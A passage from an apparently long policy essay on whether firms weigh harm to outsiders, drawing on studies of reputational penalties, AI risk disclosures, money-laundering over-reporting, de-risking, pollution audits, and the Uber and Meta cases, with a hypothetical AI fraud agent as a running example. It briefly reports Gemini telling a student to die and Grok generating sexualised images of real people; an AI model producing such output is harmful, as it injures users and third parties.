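| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None (a gain of 0.43%, not statistically significant) |

Fines were larger relative to company size for wrongs to third parties, so lenient fines do not explain why those companies' shares held up. Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss averaged 1.41 per cent of the company's value, which Armour and colleagues describe as nearly nine times the fines. If compensation is added to the fines, their averages give a ratio of about five.

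Among wrongs to customers and investors, the losses were no larger when the misconduct had clearly been profitable, which suggests that investors were not simply writing off the profits from a practice the company now had to stop. The gap between the two groups shrank from 2.8 to 1.5 percentage points but did not disappear when Armour and colleagues controlled for the size of the payment, the company's size and industry, and whether the case came after the start of the financial crisis. When they put back most of the cases they had removed, bringing the total to 80, the average loss in third-party cases was still close to zero.

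### How much 14 cases can show

The evidence that firms suffer no reputational penalty for harming third parties is weaker than the evidence of a gap between the two groups. The published statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly a 1.8 per cent reputational loss to a 2.7 per cent gain, so the sample is too small to rule out a moderate penalty.

Armour and colleagues also warn against reading the positive figure as a reward for harming outsiders. Investors may have been relieved that the regulator had not uncovered a wrong against customers.

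The type of harm also limits how widely the result applies. When a bank reports transactions badly, regulators find it harder to spot market abuse, and the harm is spread across everyone who trades. None of the 14 cases centred on a private individual whose story a newspaper could tell, so the study is better evidence about diffuse harm than about harm to one person, like the woman on the blocklist. Also, 29 of the 40 companies were financial, and people may react differently to a supermarket or a carmaker.

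### Pollution and accounting fraud

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost a statistically significant amount of market value, but that the loss was about as large as the legal penalties. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, when cases first reported at settlement were excluded, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, a share statistically indistinguishable from zero. The loss varied with the size of the eventual fine or damages, but not clearly with the type of harm.

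Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed its findings. In more recent data, they found smaller falls in share prices and, again, no significant reputational penalty on average. Legal penalties had risen in money terms but fallen relative to company value. This is discouraging for people living near a polluter, because legal penalties made up most of the punishment.

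Investors who have been deceived react very differently. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, found that American firms lost an average of 38 per cent of their market value when news of accounting misconduct came out. They attributed about two-thirds of that loss, or about 25 per cent of the firm's value, to lost reputation and less than a tenth to expected legal penalties. The difference may not be entirely due to who was harmed, because accounting fraud may also be a worse sign about a firm's management than a chemical spill.

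### When harm to strangers does cost a firm

These averages can hide large exceptions, and customers sometimes punish a firm for harming others. Barrage, Chyn and Hastings (2020), in *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship*, studied American petrol stations after BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In the month after the spill, sales at BP stations fell by about 4 per cent and their margins by about 3 cents a gallon. The spill had not made BP's petrol worse, so drivers were apparently reacting to the harm to other people and wildlife. But the reaction was modest for one of the most heavily publicised industrial accidents in American history, and margins fell less where BP had previously advertised itself as green.

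Employees can also act on behalf of strangers. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing a Pentagon project that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Skilled engineers were hard to replace, so their objections carried more weight than a stranger's complaint would have.

The robotaxi company Cruise suffered much more. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers, partly because the state said the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars, and its chief executive resigned. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024,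 citing growing competition and the cost of expansion.

The pedestrian was a third party, but her injury was expensive for Cruise for several reasons. It was immediate and obviously involved a Cruise car. Passengers and other road users could learn something from it about their own safety. Most importantly, Cruise needed permission to operate from officials who answered to the public, and its handling of the aftermath damaged its relations with them. Regulation therefore caused some of Cruise's losses, and publicity made the regulators' decision more urgent.

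A false blocklist entry shares few of these features. Nobody films it, and the woman sees the bank that closes her account, not the payments company. But the payments company needs a licence in most countries, so a regulator that took an interest in false listings could make them much more costly for the company.

Research on share prices after AI incidents is still limited. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal return of −21 per cent, but it covers only five American firms. Firms with incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow, so other problems may have contributed to the fall. A 2026 article by Jiang and colleagues found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Neither finding separates harm to customers from harm to strangers.

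### The AI risks that firms report to investors

The annual reports of companies listed in the United States must describe material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. These reports give some idea of which harms firms expect to affect their own business.

Many firms say they worry about their reputation. The Conference Board, a business research group, reported in *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) that 72 per cent of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk, up from 12 per cent in 2023. Reputation was the most common concern, cited by 38 per cent, ahead of cybersecurity at 20 per cent. PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) gives an updated figure of 83 per cent for the share that named AI as a risk in 2025.

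Companies that fear AI could damage their reputation mostly give reasons that concern people they deal with. Forty-five cited AI projects that fail to deliver what the company promised, 42 cited mistakes in AI that consumers use, and 24 cited mishandling private data. *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* (Vien, 2025) also lists bias and fairness, which could include harm to outsiders. But the Conference Board has no separate category for such harm. The closest is unsettled legal questions, such as who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm, which six companies mentioned.

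Firms also write much less about reputation than about the law. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) closely examines the AI risks described in 50 companies' annual filings. On average, a filing contained 11 sentences on legal risks, 8 on competition, 5 on risks to society and 2 on reputation. The largest technology companies tended to blame risks to society on other people's misuse of AI and rarely mentioned their own part in them.

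*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between real harm and what firms report. It matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies that had provided or deployed the systems, and checked whether each company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. For half of the incidents, the company had not. Companies had disclosed the type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society's information, politics or distribution of power.

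In November 2024, Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent. Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk posed by the chatbot but omitted the type posed by the search changes.

Companies had not disclosed the type of risk for 78 per cent of incidents that harmed society as a whole, compared with 41 per cent of those that harmed individuals or organisations. This fits the theory that firms pay more attention when someone is in a position to complain. Companies were also more likely to have warned of the risk beforehand if they had provided the AI (58 per cent of incidents) than if they had only deployed it, as the payments company did (24 per cent).

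Some findings point the other way. Among incidents whose type of risk appeared in filings, more than half had at least one passage naming someone other than the company as harmed. Disclosure is also improving quickly. The share of incidents with an undisclosed risk type fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. For discrimination and toxic content that harmed groups or society, it fell from 85 per cent before 2024 to 3 per cent since. The share barely changed for harms to the information ecosystem and the other social systems.

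A company can easily give a general warning, though. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, followed 307 incidents at 21 companies into the companies' later filings. Allmendinger and colleagues report that 1.3 per cent of these incidents received a specific mention. Only 1 per cent led a company to revise its warning to refer to the incident.

Companies may still consider outsiders when they write runtime policies. The law requires them to disclose risks that matter to investors, and a false blocklist entry is far too small to qualify at a large company. The payments company could have an excellent rule against false listings and never mention it. But if harm to strangers regularly damaged firms' reputations, we would expect companies to mention such harm more often in documents written to warn shareholders.

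### What a policy based on reputation would catch

A payments company that feared for its reputation would have good reason to stop its agent from insulting customers, refusing valid refunds or leaking card numbers. Customers notice these mistakes, know whom to blame and can leave. The company would have much less reason to worry about delays that the agent's careless entries cause for loan applicants, because those delays are hard to trace.

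The British results suggest how differently the company might treat two people whom its agent suspects on the same evidence. Suppose that the company is worth $1 billion and that one false listing in 10,000 leads a regulator to make a public announcement. If the victims are customers, a 2.31 per cent loss would cost the company $23.1 million, or an average of $2,310 per false listing. With the $40 it expects to pay in compensation, the total is $2,350. If the victims are strangers and the company suffers no reputational loss, its expected cost per false listing is still $40.

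If a missed thief costs $200, as assumed earlier, the company would list a customer only if it was at least 92 per cent sure of fraud, which is very close to the 91 per cent it would require if it counted everyone's losses. It would list a stranger if it was 17 per cent sure. The $5 check on when a resident moved in would save the company about $118 per case for customers and $2 for strangers. A policy engine could easily require the check only when the name matches a customer's account.

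Fear of publicity can also lead a firm to hide harm instead of preventing it, as DuPont did when it kept test results from its neighbours. A company might, for instance, give an extra review to entries about journalists and politicians, who can turn a false listing into news, but not to anyone else's.

However, even a small penalty for harming strangers would change the rule. The check would pay for itself if a scandal about strangers cost the company $600,000, or 0.06 per cent of its value. The 14 British cases cannot rule out a penalty of that size. Even then, the company would gain by listing any stranger it thought had more than a one-in-three chance of being a thief.

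## What compliance programmes have done for people outside the firm

When neither lawsuits nor publicity makes a firm take outsiders into account, the government can order it to. It does so through a compliance regime, meaning the laws, internal controls, reports and inspections that make firms follow a public rule. The firm still acts on its own expected losses, but these now include the penalty for breaking the rule. How well outsiders fare depends largely on which mistakes the government penalises and how it detects them.

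### Why banks report too much

A bank looking for money laundering, like the fraud agent, must decide whom to report on thin evidence. American banks send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. A bank may have to pay a heavy fine for failing to report a launderer, but it usually pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer, because it must keep the report secret from her and the law protects it from lawsuits over the report.

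*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models how a bank responds to these one-sided incentives. The bank pays to monitor a transfer, gets an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering, and decides whether to report it. The authorities can see whether the bank filed a report but not how strong its suspicion was, and they choose how hard to investigate. If they uncover laundering that the bank did not report, they fine the bank.

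Suppose 100 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90 per cent of the time. The bank would find 180 transfers suspicious, 90 of them laundering and 90 innocent. A report on a suspicious transfer raises the probability of laundering from 10 to 50 per cent, which is useful to an investigator. Only 10 of the other 820 transfers, about 1.2 per cent, are laundering.

The bank will still report a transfer that looks innocent if

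β × I × F > c

Here β is the probability that the transfer is laundering after all, I is the chance that the authorities discover this without a report, F is the fine and c is the cost of filing. If filing costs $50 and the authorities would discover 2 per cent of unreported laundering, the two sides are equal at a fine of $205,000. With any larger fine, the bank saves money by reporting all 1,000 transfers, and the authorities no longer learn anything from its reports. A very small fine also fails, because if monitoring costs $9 a transfer, a bank facing a fine below $10,000 would do better not to monitor at all.

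In this example, Takáts's formulas imply that the authorities would successfully investigate 82 per cent of the reported transfers and 2 per cent of the rest, and would catch 74 of the 100 cases of laundering. If the bank reported all 1,000 transfers, the authorities would spread the same 164 successful investigations across them and catch about 16 cases.

Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report. Every needless report makes the others less informative, and the fee would charge banks for this externality. The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The authorities would then investigate harder, so a bank would be more likely to pay the fine, and a smaller fine would deter it equally well.

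American data from the time fit the model. FinCEN's fines for failures to report grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and banks filed more reports every year, including one that wrongly cast suspicion on the former presidential candidate Bob Dole. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But this is weak evidence that excessive reporting caused the decline, because prosecutors had other priorities after the September 2001 attacks and the figures cover only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence.

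Financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025) shows that ten firms filed about 45 per cent of the 2024 total. Penalties in fiscal 2025 exceeded $1.3 billion, nearly all from TD Bank.

The reports remain useful, whereas in the extreme version of the model they would become useless. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches of its data in 2025. Of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal division opened that year, 11.7 per cent began with a filing from a bank or other firm. Investigators also look up old reports when they already have a suspect, a use that Takáts's model leaves out. But when the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed its members for *Getting to Effectiveness*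 (2018), it found that law enforcement typically followed up about 4 per cent of their suspicious activity reports.

Italian evidence also goes against the extreme version. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, found that banks filed more reports after being inspected, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Regulatory pressure can therefore produce useful information as well as defensive paperwork. Regulators in America and Europe have also tried to reduce needless reports by telling banks to focus on the greatest risks, as dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) explain in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*.

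The model can be applied to a regulator that fines the payments company for every thief its agent misses but ignores false listings. In the earlier example, a missed thief cost the company $200, and it listed anyone with more than a 17 per cent chance of being a thief. An expected fine of $800 would raise the cost of a missed thief to $1,000 and lower the threshold to 4 per cent. The company would then list many more innocent people while complying with a rule meant to protect the public.

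### Dropping whole groups of customers

Banks can also avoid penalties by refusing to deal with people who might cause trouble, a practice known as de-risking. The US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking defined it as making "wholesale, indiscriminate decisions about broad categories of customers", according to Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy*.

Suppose a small money-transfer business earns its bank $3,000 a year and costs $2,500 a year to check properly. Each year there is also a 1-in-10,000 chance that the business will expose the bank to a $10 million fine, an expected cost of $1,000. The bank therefore expects to lose $500 a year by keeping the account. Since the checks are what make these clients unprofitable, the bank closes all their accounts instead of finding out which clients are honest. Migrants who used these businesses to send money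 home may lose far more than $500 between them, but the bank doesn't count their loss.

Fear of fines only partly explains de-risking. Thomson Reuters reported that the Treasury concluded profitability was the main factor, with compliance costs a key part of it. The Treasury also found that de-risking hampers remittances and drives money out of the regulated financial system, according to ICBA's *Treasury calls for response to de-risking* (2023). This can undermine the purpose of the rules, because the authorities know less about money that moves outside banks.

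The best measurements of the harm come from correspondent banking, in which large international banks handle foreign payments for smaller local ones. In June 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay American authorities $8.9 billion for violating sanctions on Sudan, Cuba and Iran. That was far more than the $1.1 billion it had set aside and the previous record of $1.9 billion, paid by HSBC. Other correspondent banks then reconsidered their risks and cut off many local banks.

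In *Broken Relationships* (2023), Borchert, De Haas and colleagues studied exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey. They compared firms in towns where at least one bank branch had lost a correspondent bank with similar firms in towns where none had yet. Relative to the comparison group, the probability that a firm exported fell by 3.8 percentage points immediately and by 35.2 points after four years. Domestic sales made up for only part of the loss, and after four years employment was 11.8 per cent lower than at similar firms.

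A later analysis by the same team compared firms by their main bank instead of their town. It found that the probability of exporting fell by 5.2 percentage points at first and by 19.8 points after four years, according to a summary reprinted in IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024). The two methods measure slightly different things, but the gap between 35 and 20 points suggests the size of the long-term effect is uncertain. Both analyses found a drop in exporting, and the forthcoming version of *Broken Relationships*, by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, adds that some firms closed entirely.

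The timing and the banks' own accounts make compliance costs a convincing explanation for the exporters' lost business, though there might have been other reasons. Borchert and colleagues also surveyed 91 local banks in 28 economies about the main reason correspondent banking had declined. Too little business to justify the cost of checking customers was chosen by 37 per cent, stricter enforcement of the rules on money laundering and terrorist finance by 32 per cent, and weaker demand by only 3 per cent.

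A Croatian manufacturer may never have dealt with the correspondent bank in New York or Frankfurt that cut off its local bank, and the workers who lost their jobs because of that bank's caution almost certainly hadn't. Such layoffs are the strongest evidence that a firm can harm outsiders by being careful on its own behalf. These studies don't establish that the stricter enforcement did more harm than good, because none of them measured how much crime it prevented. Some of the crime may have moved. University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes research co-authored by the economist Alessandro Peri on how anti-laundering rules in one part of the world can cause laundering to take hold elsewhere.

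An agent could make de-risking cheaper and faster. If a regulator fined the payments company whenever its agent mishandled a case involving a recent change of address, the company could write a runtime policy that blocked payments to anyone who had moved in the past year. The policy would be simple to enforce and would eliminate that type of violation, but it would also stop payments to many honest people.

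### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Banks' reports are flawed partly because the government penalises only one kind of error. Auditing can fail even when the rule is sound, because firms often choose and pay their own auditors.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high potential to pollute must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups and changed the auditors' incentives in one.

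| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about $480 on average | A central pool, about $900 on average |
| Rechecks | None that auditors knew of | Unannounced visits to recheck 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors in the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | About 29% | About 5% |

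Under the usual system, a full audit of a textile factory would have cost roughly $800, far more than most factories paid. Many auditors apparently made up some results instead of taking the measurements. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of readings for particulates, a common air pollutant, were above the legal limit, but independent engineers who measured the same chimneys found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

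The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked both under the new rules and outside them, and they reported more honestly under the new rules, so better auditors do not explain the change.

Six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the other group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved them for extreme violations. People living near the worst polluters therefore probably gained the most. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, and many factories continued to break the law.

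The average reduction also depends partly on a few factories with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and rechecks, because every factory in the reformed group got all three. The effect of rewarding accuracy can be partly separated, because the reward began only in the second year, and auditors' reported pollution levels jumped when it did.

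*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande, Ryan and Sudarshan, 2025) reports a later experiment with factories in Surat, a city in Gujarat. All the factories had to install devices that continuously measured their particulate emissions. Half of them, chosen at random, also had to hold a tradable permit for every kilogram they emitted. These factories emitted 20 to 30 per cent less than the others. Since both groups had the same devices, the reduction came from making factories pay for their emissions.

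### Inspections and fines

Governments can also send their own inspectors, but it is hard to tell how much good they do. Inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident, and a better year tends to follow an unusually bad one even without an inspection. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) therefore warns that ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate.

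California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which allows a fairer comparison. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not. The inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told a US House committee. The study detected no harm to the firms' survival, sales or employment.

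The result shows that outside checks can make firms safer at little cost to them, but these checks mainly benefited employees. An employer has to compensate an injured worker and may have to replace them, so an inspector who points out a faulty guard rail can save the employer money. A payments company saves almost nothing by avoiding a false listing, so an inspector might need a larger penalty to have the same effect.

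Inspections can also miss the firms that do the most harm. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo and colleagues, 2018) describes another experiment in Gujarat, in which the regulator doubled the rate of inspections at some factories and assigned the extra inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly, apparently because random visits found fewer extreme polluters than visits chosen by officials. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimated that the US federal workplace safety agency could have prevented over twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose where to inspect. Random checks are good for estimating how often a problem occurs, but a regulator with few inspectors may prevent more harm by inspecting where it expects problems.

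Fining one firm also affects others. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied 217 American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. They estimated that an additional fine for water pollution reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the one that was fined. Their managers seem to have learned that the regulator was willing to fine mills, and raised their estimate of their own risk.

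The fines averaged only $48,000, so the money was probably less important than the signal. Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from formal warnings and orders that cost the mills nothing directly. An extra inspection had much less effect than an extra fine, although the mills already received about one inspection a year.

These results are encouraging for outsiders, since people who fish or swim downstream may have no dealings with the mill. But the estimates rest on 24 fines, and the mills reported their own emissions. Some managers might have responded to a fine by hiding violations instead of preventing them. Shimshack and Ward tested for this by comparing reports from months with and without an inspector on site and found no significant difference. The threat of prison probably discouraged false reporting. Regulators had set no PFOA limit for DuPont to report against, so its neighbours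 had no such protection.

Publicity about a penalty can also improve safety at other firms. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson studied the American workplace safety agency's press releases about large penalties. After a press release, nearby workplaces in the same industry committed fewer violations, and Johnson estimated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement. Harm that customers would have ignored can therefore damage a firm's reputation once a regulator has investigated it and named the firm.

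Fines improved the mills' behaviour but made banks report and exclude too many people. One difference is that the banks' fines were far larger. Another is who bears the burden of extra caution. A mill that overreacts to a fine spends more of its own money on filters and the river gets cleaner, while a bank that overreacts closes customers' accounts. The fraud agent is more like the bank, since almost every precaution against missing a thief exposes some innocent person to suspicion.

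### Safety plans that firms write themselves

Regulators cannot set a limit on false listings as easily as on waste water, and a rule that suits a payments company may make no sense for a hospital. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and Lazer examined how the government can require each firm to study its own risks and write a plan to control them, instead of telling firms which equipment to use or what results to achieve. American food processors, for example, must identify the steps at which food could become contaminated, set limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, and record whether they meet them.

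Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach works best when firms differ too much for one technical rule and when the government cannot easily measure results. Both conditions apply to AI agents. A firm knows which tools its agent can use, and it might notice a risk it had overlooked while planning. For example, a payments company that had to list everyone its agent could harm would probably think of people who had recently moved house.

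Under the second condition, the government can't measure the results, so it will also struggle to tell a good plan from a bad one. This matters much more when the people at risk are strangers to the firm than when the firm has its own reasons to want the plan to work, as a food company does if contaminated meat would drive away its customers.

Some evidence suggests that mandatory planning helps people outside the firm. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared factories in 14 American states that required pollution-prevention plans with factories in other states. Toxic releases fell by roughly 30 per cent more where the state required planning, but the benefit lasted only about six years. Firms may have made the cheap improvements first and then had little reason to continue. The factories also reported their own releases, so part of the reduction could reflect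 changes in reporting.

Krawiec is much more sceptical in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). American law often treats a firm more leniently if it has a compliance programme. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, an effective programme takes three points off a convicted firm's culpability score, which cuts the recommended range of fines by 60 per cent for a firm that starts at the standard five points. Judges and prosecutors cannot easily tell whether a programme works, so a firm can write a code of conduct, train its staff and get the lower fine without changing how it makes money. Krawiec warns that the public may end up with less deterrence and a lot of expensive paperwork.

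Bennear's results suggest that Krawiec's criticism does not apply to every programme. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel help explain why some firms are more serious than others. They studied American firms that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law, and found that firms were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them closely. Self-regulation seems to work better alongside inspections than in place of them.

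### Checking an agent's log

A policy engine can record every action an agent proposes, the score it received and the rule that allowed it. This gives auditors far more detail than a factory that measures its emissions three times a year. But the Surat experiment suggests that recording what a firm does may not, by itself, change its behaviour much. Auditors can also use the log to check whether the company followed its own rules, but this doesn't establish whether the people it listed were guilty.

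Suppose the payments company adds 5,000 entries to its blocklist in a year, 1,000 of them false, and hires an auditor to check the log. The auditor confirms that all 5,000 entries met the company's own rules on permissions, fraud scores and customer data, including the entry for the woman who moved in after the thief. Even an honest auditor could miss the false entries, because the company asked only whether its software had worked.

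An audit modelled on Gujarat's would produce a different result. A regulator would assign the auditor and pay them from a common fund, and the auditor would pick 200 entries at random and investigate who had committed the fraud. About 40 would turn out to be false, which would put the overall rate between roughly 14 and 26 per cent, precise enough to reveal a serious problem. At $150 per investigation, the audit would cost $30,000, compared with the $2 million of harm that the false entries do at $2,000 each. Some cases would remain unresolved, since establishing who ordered a stolen television is harder than remeasuring smoke. A second auditor could recheck some findings without warning, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

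The regulator would also need to fine the company for the false entries the auditor found. Since the auditor samples one entry in 25, a fine of $50,000 for each false entry found would cost the company an average of $2,000 for every false entry on the list, equal to the harm each one causes. The company would then list only people it was about 91 per cent sure had committed fraud, the same threshold it would use if it counted everyone's losses.

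A fine on false listings alone could still go wrong as de-risking did. If the company feared the fine more than thieves, it might stop listing anyone, and other firms would lose a useful warning. To detect this, the auditor would also need to sample the suspects whom the agent decided not to list. The log would have to include those suspects, so the regulator could not let the company decide what to record.

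Too much caution inside the company could also cause a version of crying wolf. Suppose the policy engine paused all 5,000 entries for an employee's approval. The employee couldn't tell from the pauses which entries were doubtful, just as investigators can't tell which transfers are laundering if every transfer is reported. Someone with nearly a hundred entries to approve each week might soon start approving them without checking, and the log would still show that a person had approved every one. If the engine paused only entries that relied on a single address match, the employee would have time to find out when the resident moved in.

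Even a well-designed audit of the blocklist would miss the most diffuse harm, which is loan applicants each losing ten minutes to an extra document check. Those applicants appear in the lenders' records, not the payments company's, so an auditor would need data from the lenders to find them.

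## Automated controls set to suit their operators: Uber, Meta and X

Companies rarely let outsiders see how they set their automated controls, so the settings tend to become public only after something has gone badly wrong. Uber's became public after one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, Meta's after a reporter saw its internal documents, and X's after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised pictures of real people. Each company used software that automatically allowed or blocked actions, and had chosen how readily that software would intervene, though none was running a policy engine for AI agents.

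### Uber's delayed brakes

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not decide legal liability, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

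Uber's software classified a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. It then held off braking for one second, or until the test driver took over, while it checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path. It did not alert the driver when this second began. Afterwards, it braked hard only if that would still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

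Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. That was a legitimate concern, because sudden braking can hurt people in the car behind. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though not necessarily because the test car had braked suddenly.

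The car's records show what happened in the last few seconds.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternately an unknown object and a vehicle, either stationary or moving along the next lane | Continued at about 45 mph |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not in the car's path | Continued at about 45 mph |
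| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | Began the one-second delay at 43 mph |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gently |
| 0.02 | | The driver took the wheel at 39 mph |

The software detected Herzberg in good time but failed to predict where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its test drivers to watch for such pedestrians, whom they met routinely.

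In addition to the one-second delay, Uber limited how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at 7 metres per second squared from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed to a little under 20 mph. With the limit on build-up, the car would still have hit her at somewhere between 30 and 35 mph, even without the delay.

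Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. The Volvo system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

This left the test driver as the last safeguard. Uber put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it cut the number to one. It told the NTSB that this let it run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made the second person's job simple enough for the driver to take on. On the night of the crash, the driver was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react.

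Uber could have foreseen this. It had already caught 18 test drivers breaking its phone policy, yet it seldom checked the recordings from the driver-facing camera in every car. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at watching for failures in automated systems, especially when failures are rare. A firm that relies on an employee to approve its agent's actions has the same problem.

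The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's light oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver, the only person charged, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

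Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks for an undisclosed sum. It stopped testing on public roads for nine months, lost permission to test in Arizona and closed its operation in Tempe. When it resumed testing in Pittsburgh, it had removed the one-second delay, put a second person back in each car and limited the cars to 25 mph. Uber reported no increase in false alarms at that speed, but this does not show that the delay was unnecessary at 45 mph. It also told the NTSB that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided hitting Herzberg.

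### Meta's 95 per cent rule

In November 2025 Reuters described internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, in an article from a series reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024 Meta projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 per cent of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion. It estimated that its users saw 15 billion scam advertisements with clear signs of fraud each day, and that these earned it about $7 billion a year.

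Meta's software estimated how likely each advertiser was to be committing fraud, and Meta banned advertisers only if the estimate was at least 95 per cent. If the software rated 100 advertisers at 94 per cent, and the ratings were accurate, Meta would let 94 fraudsters keep advertising to avoid banning six honest firms.

The payments company did the opposite and set a threshold of only 17 per cent for listing strangers, but both companies preferred mistakes that would harm other people. Meta loses business when it bans an honest advertiser, but loses little when a scammer cheats a user.

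A high threshold alone is not evidence of bad faith. A wrongful ban can ruin a small business that depends on Facebook for customers, and in the blocklist example, counting everyone's losses gave a threshold of 91 per cent. Meta's other rules are more revealing, because it blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open.

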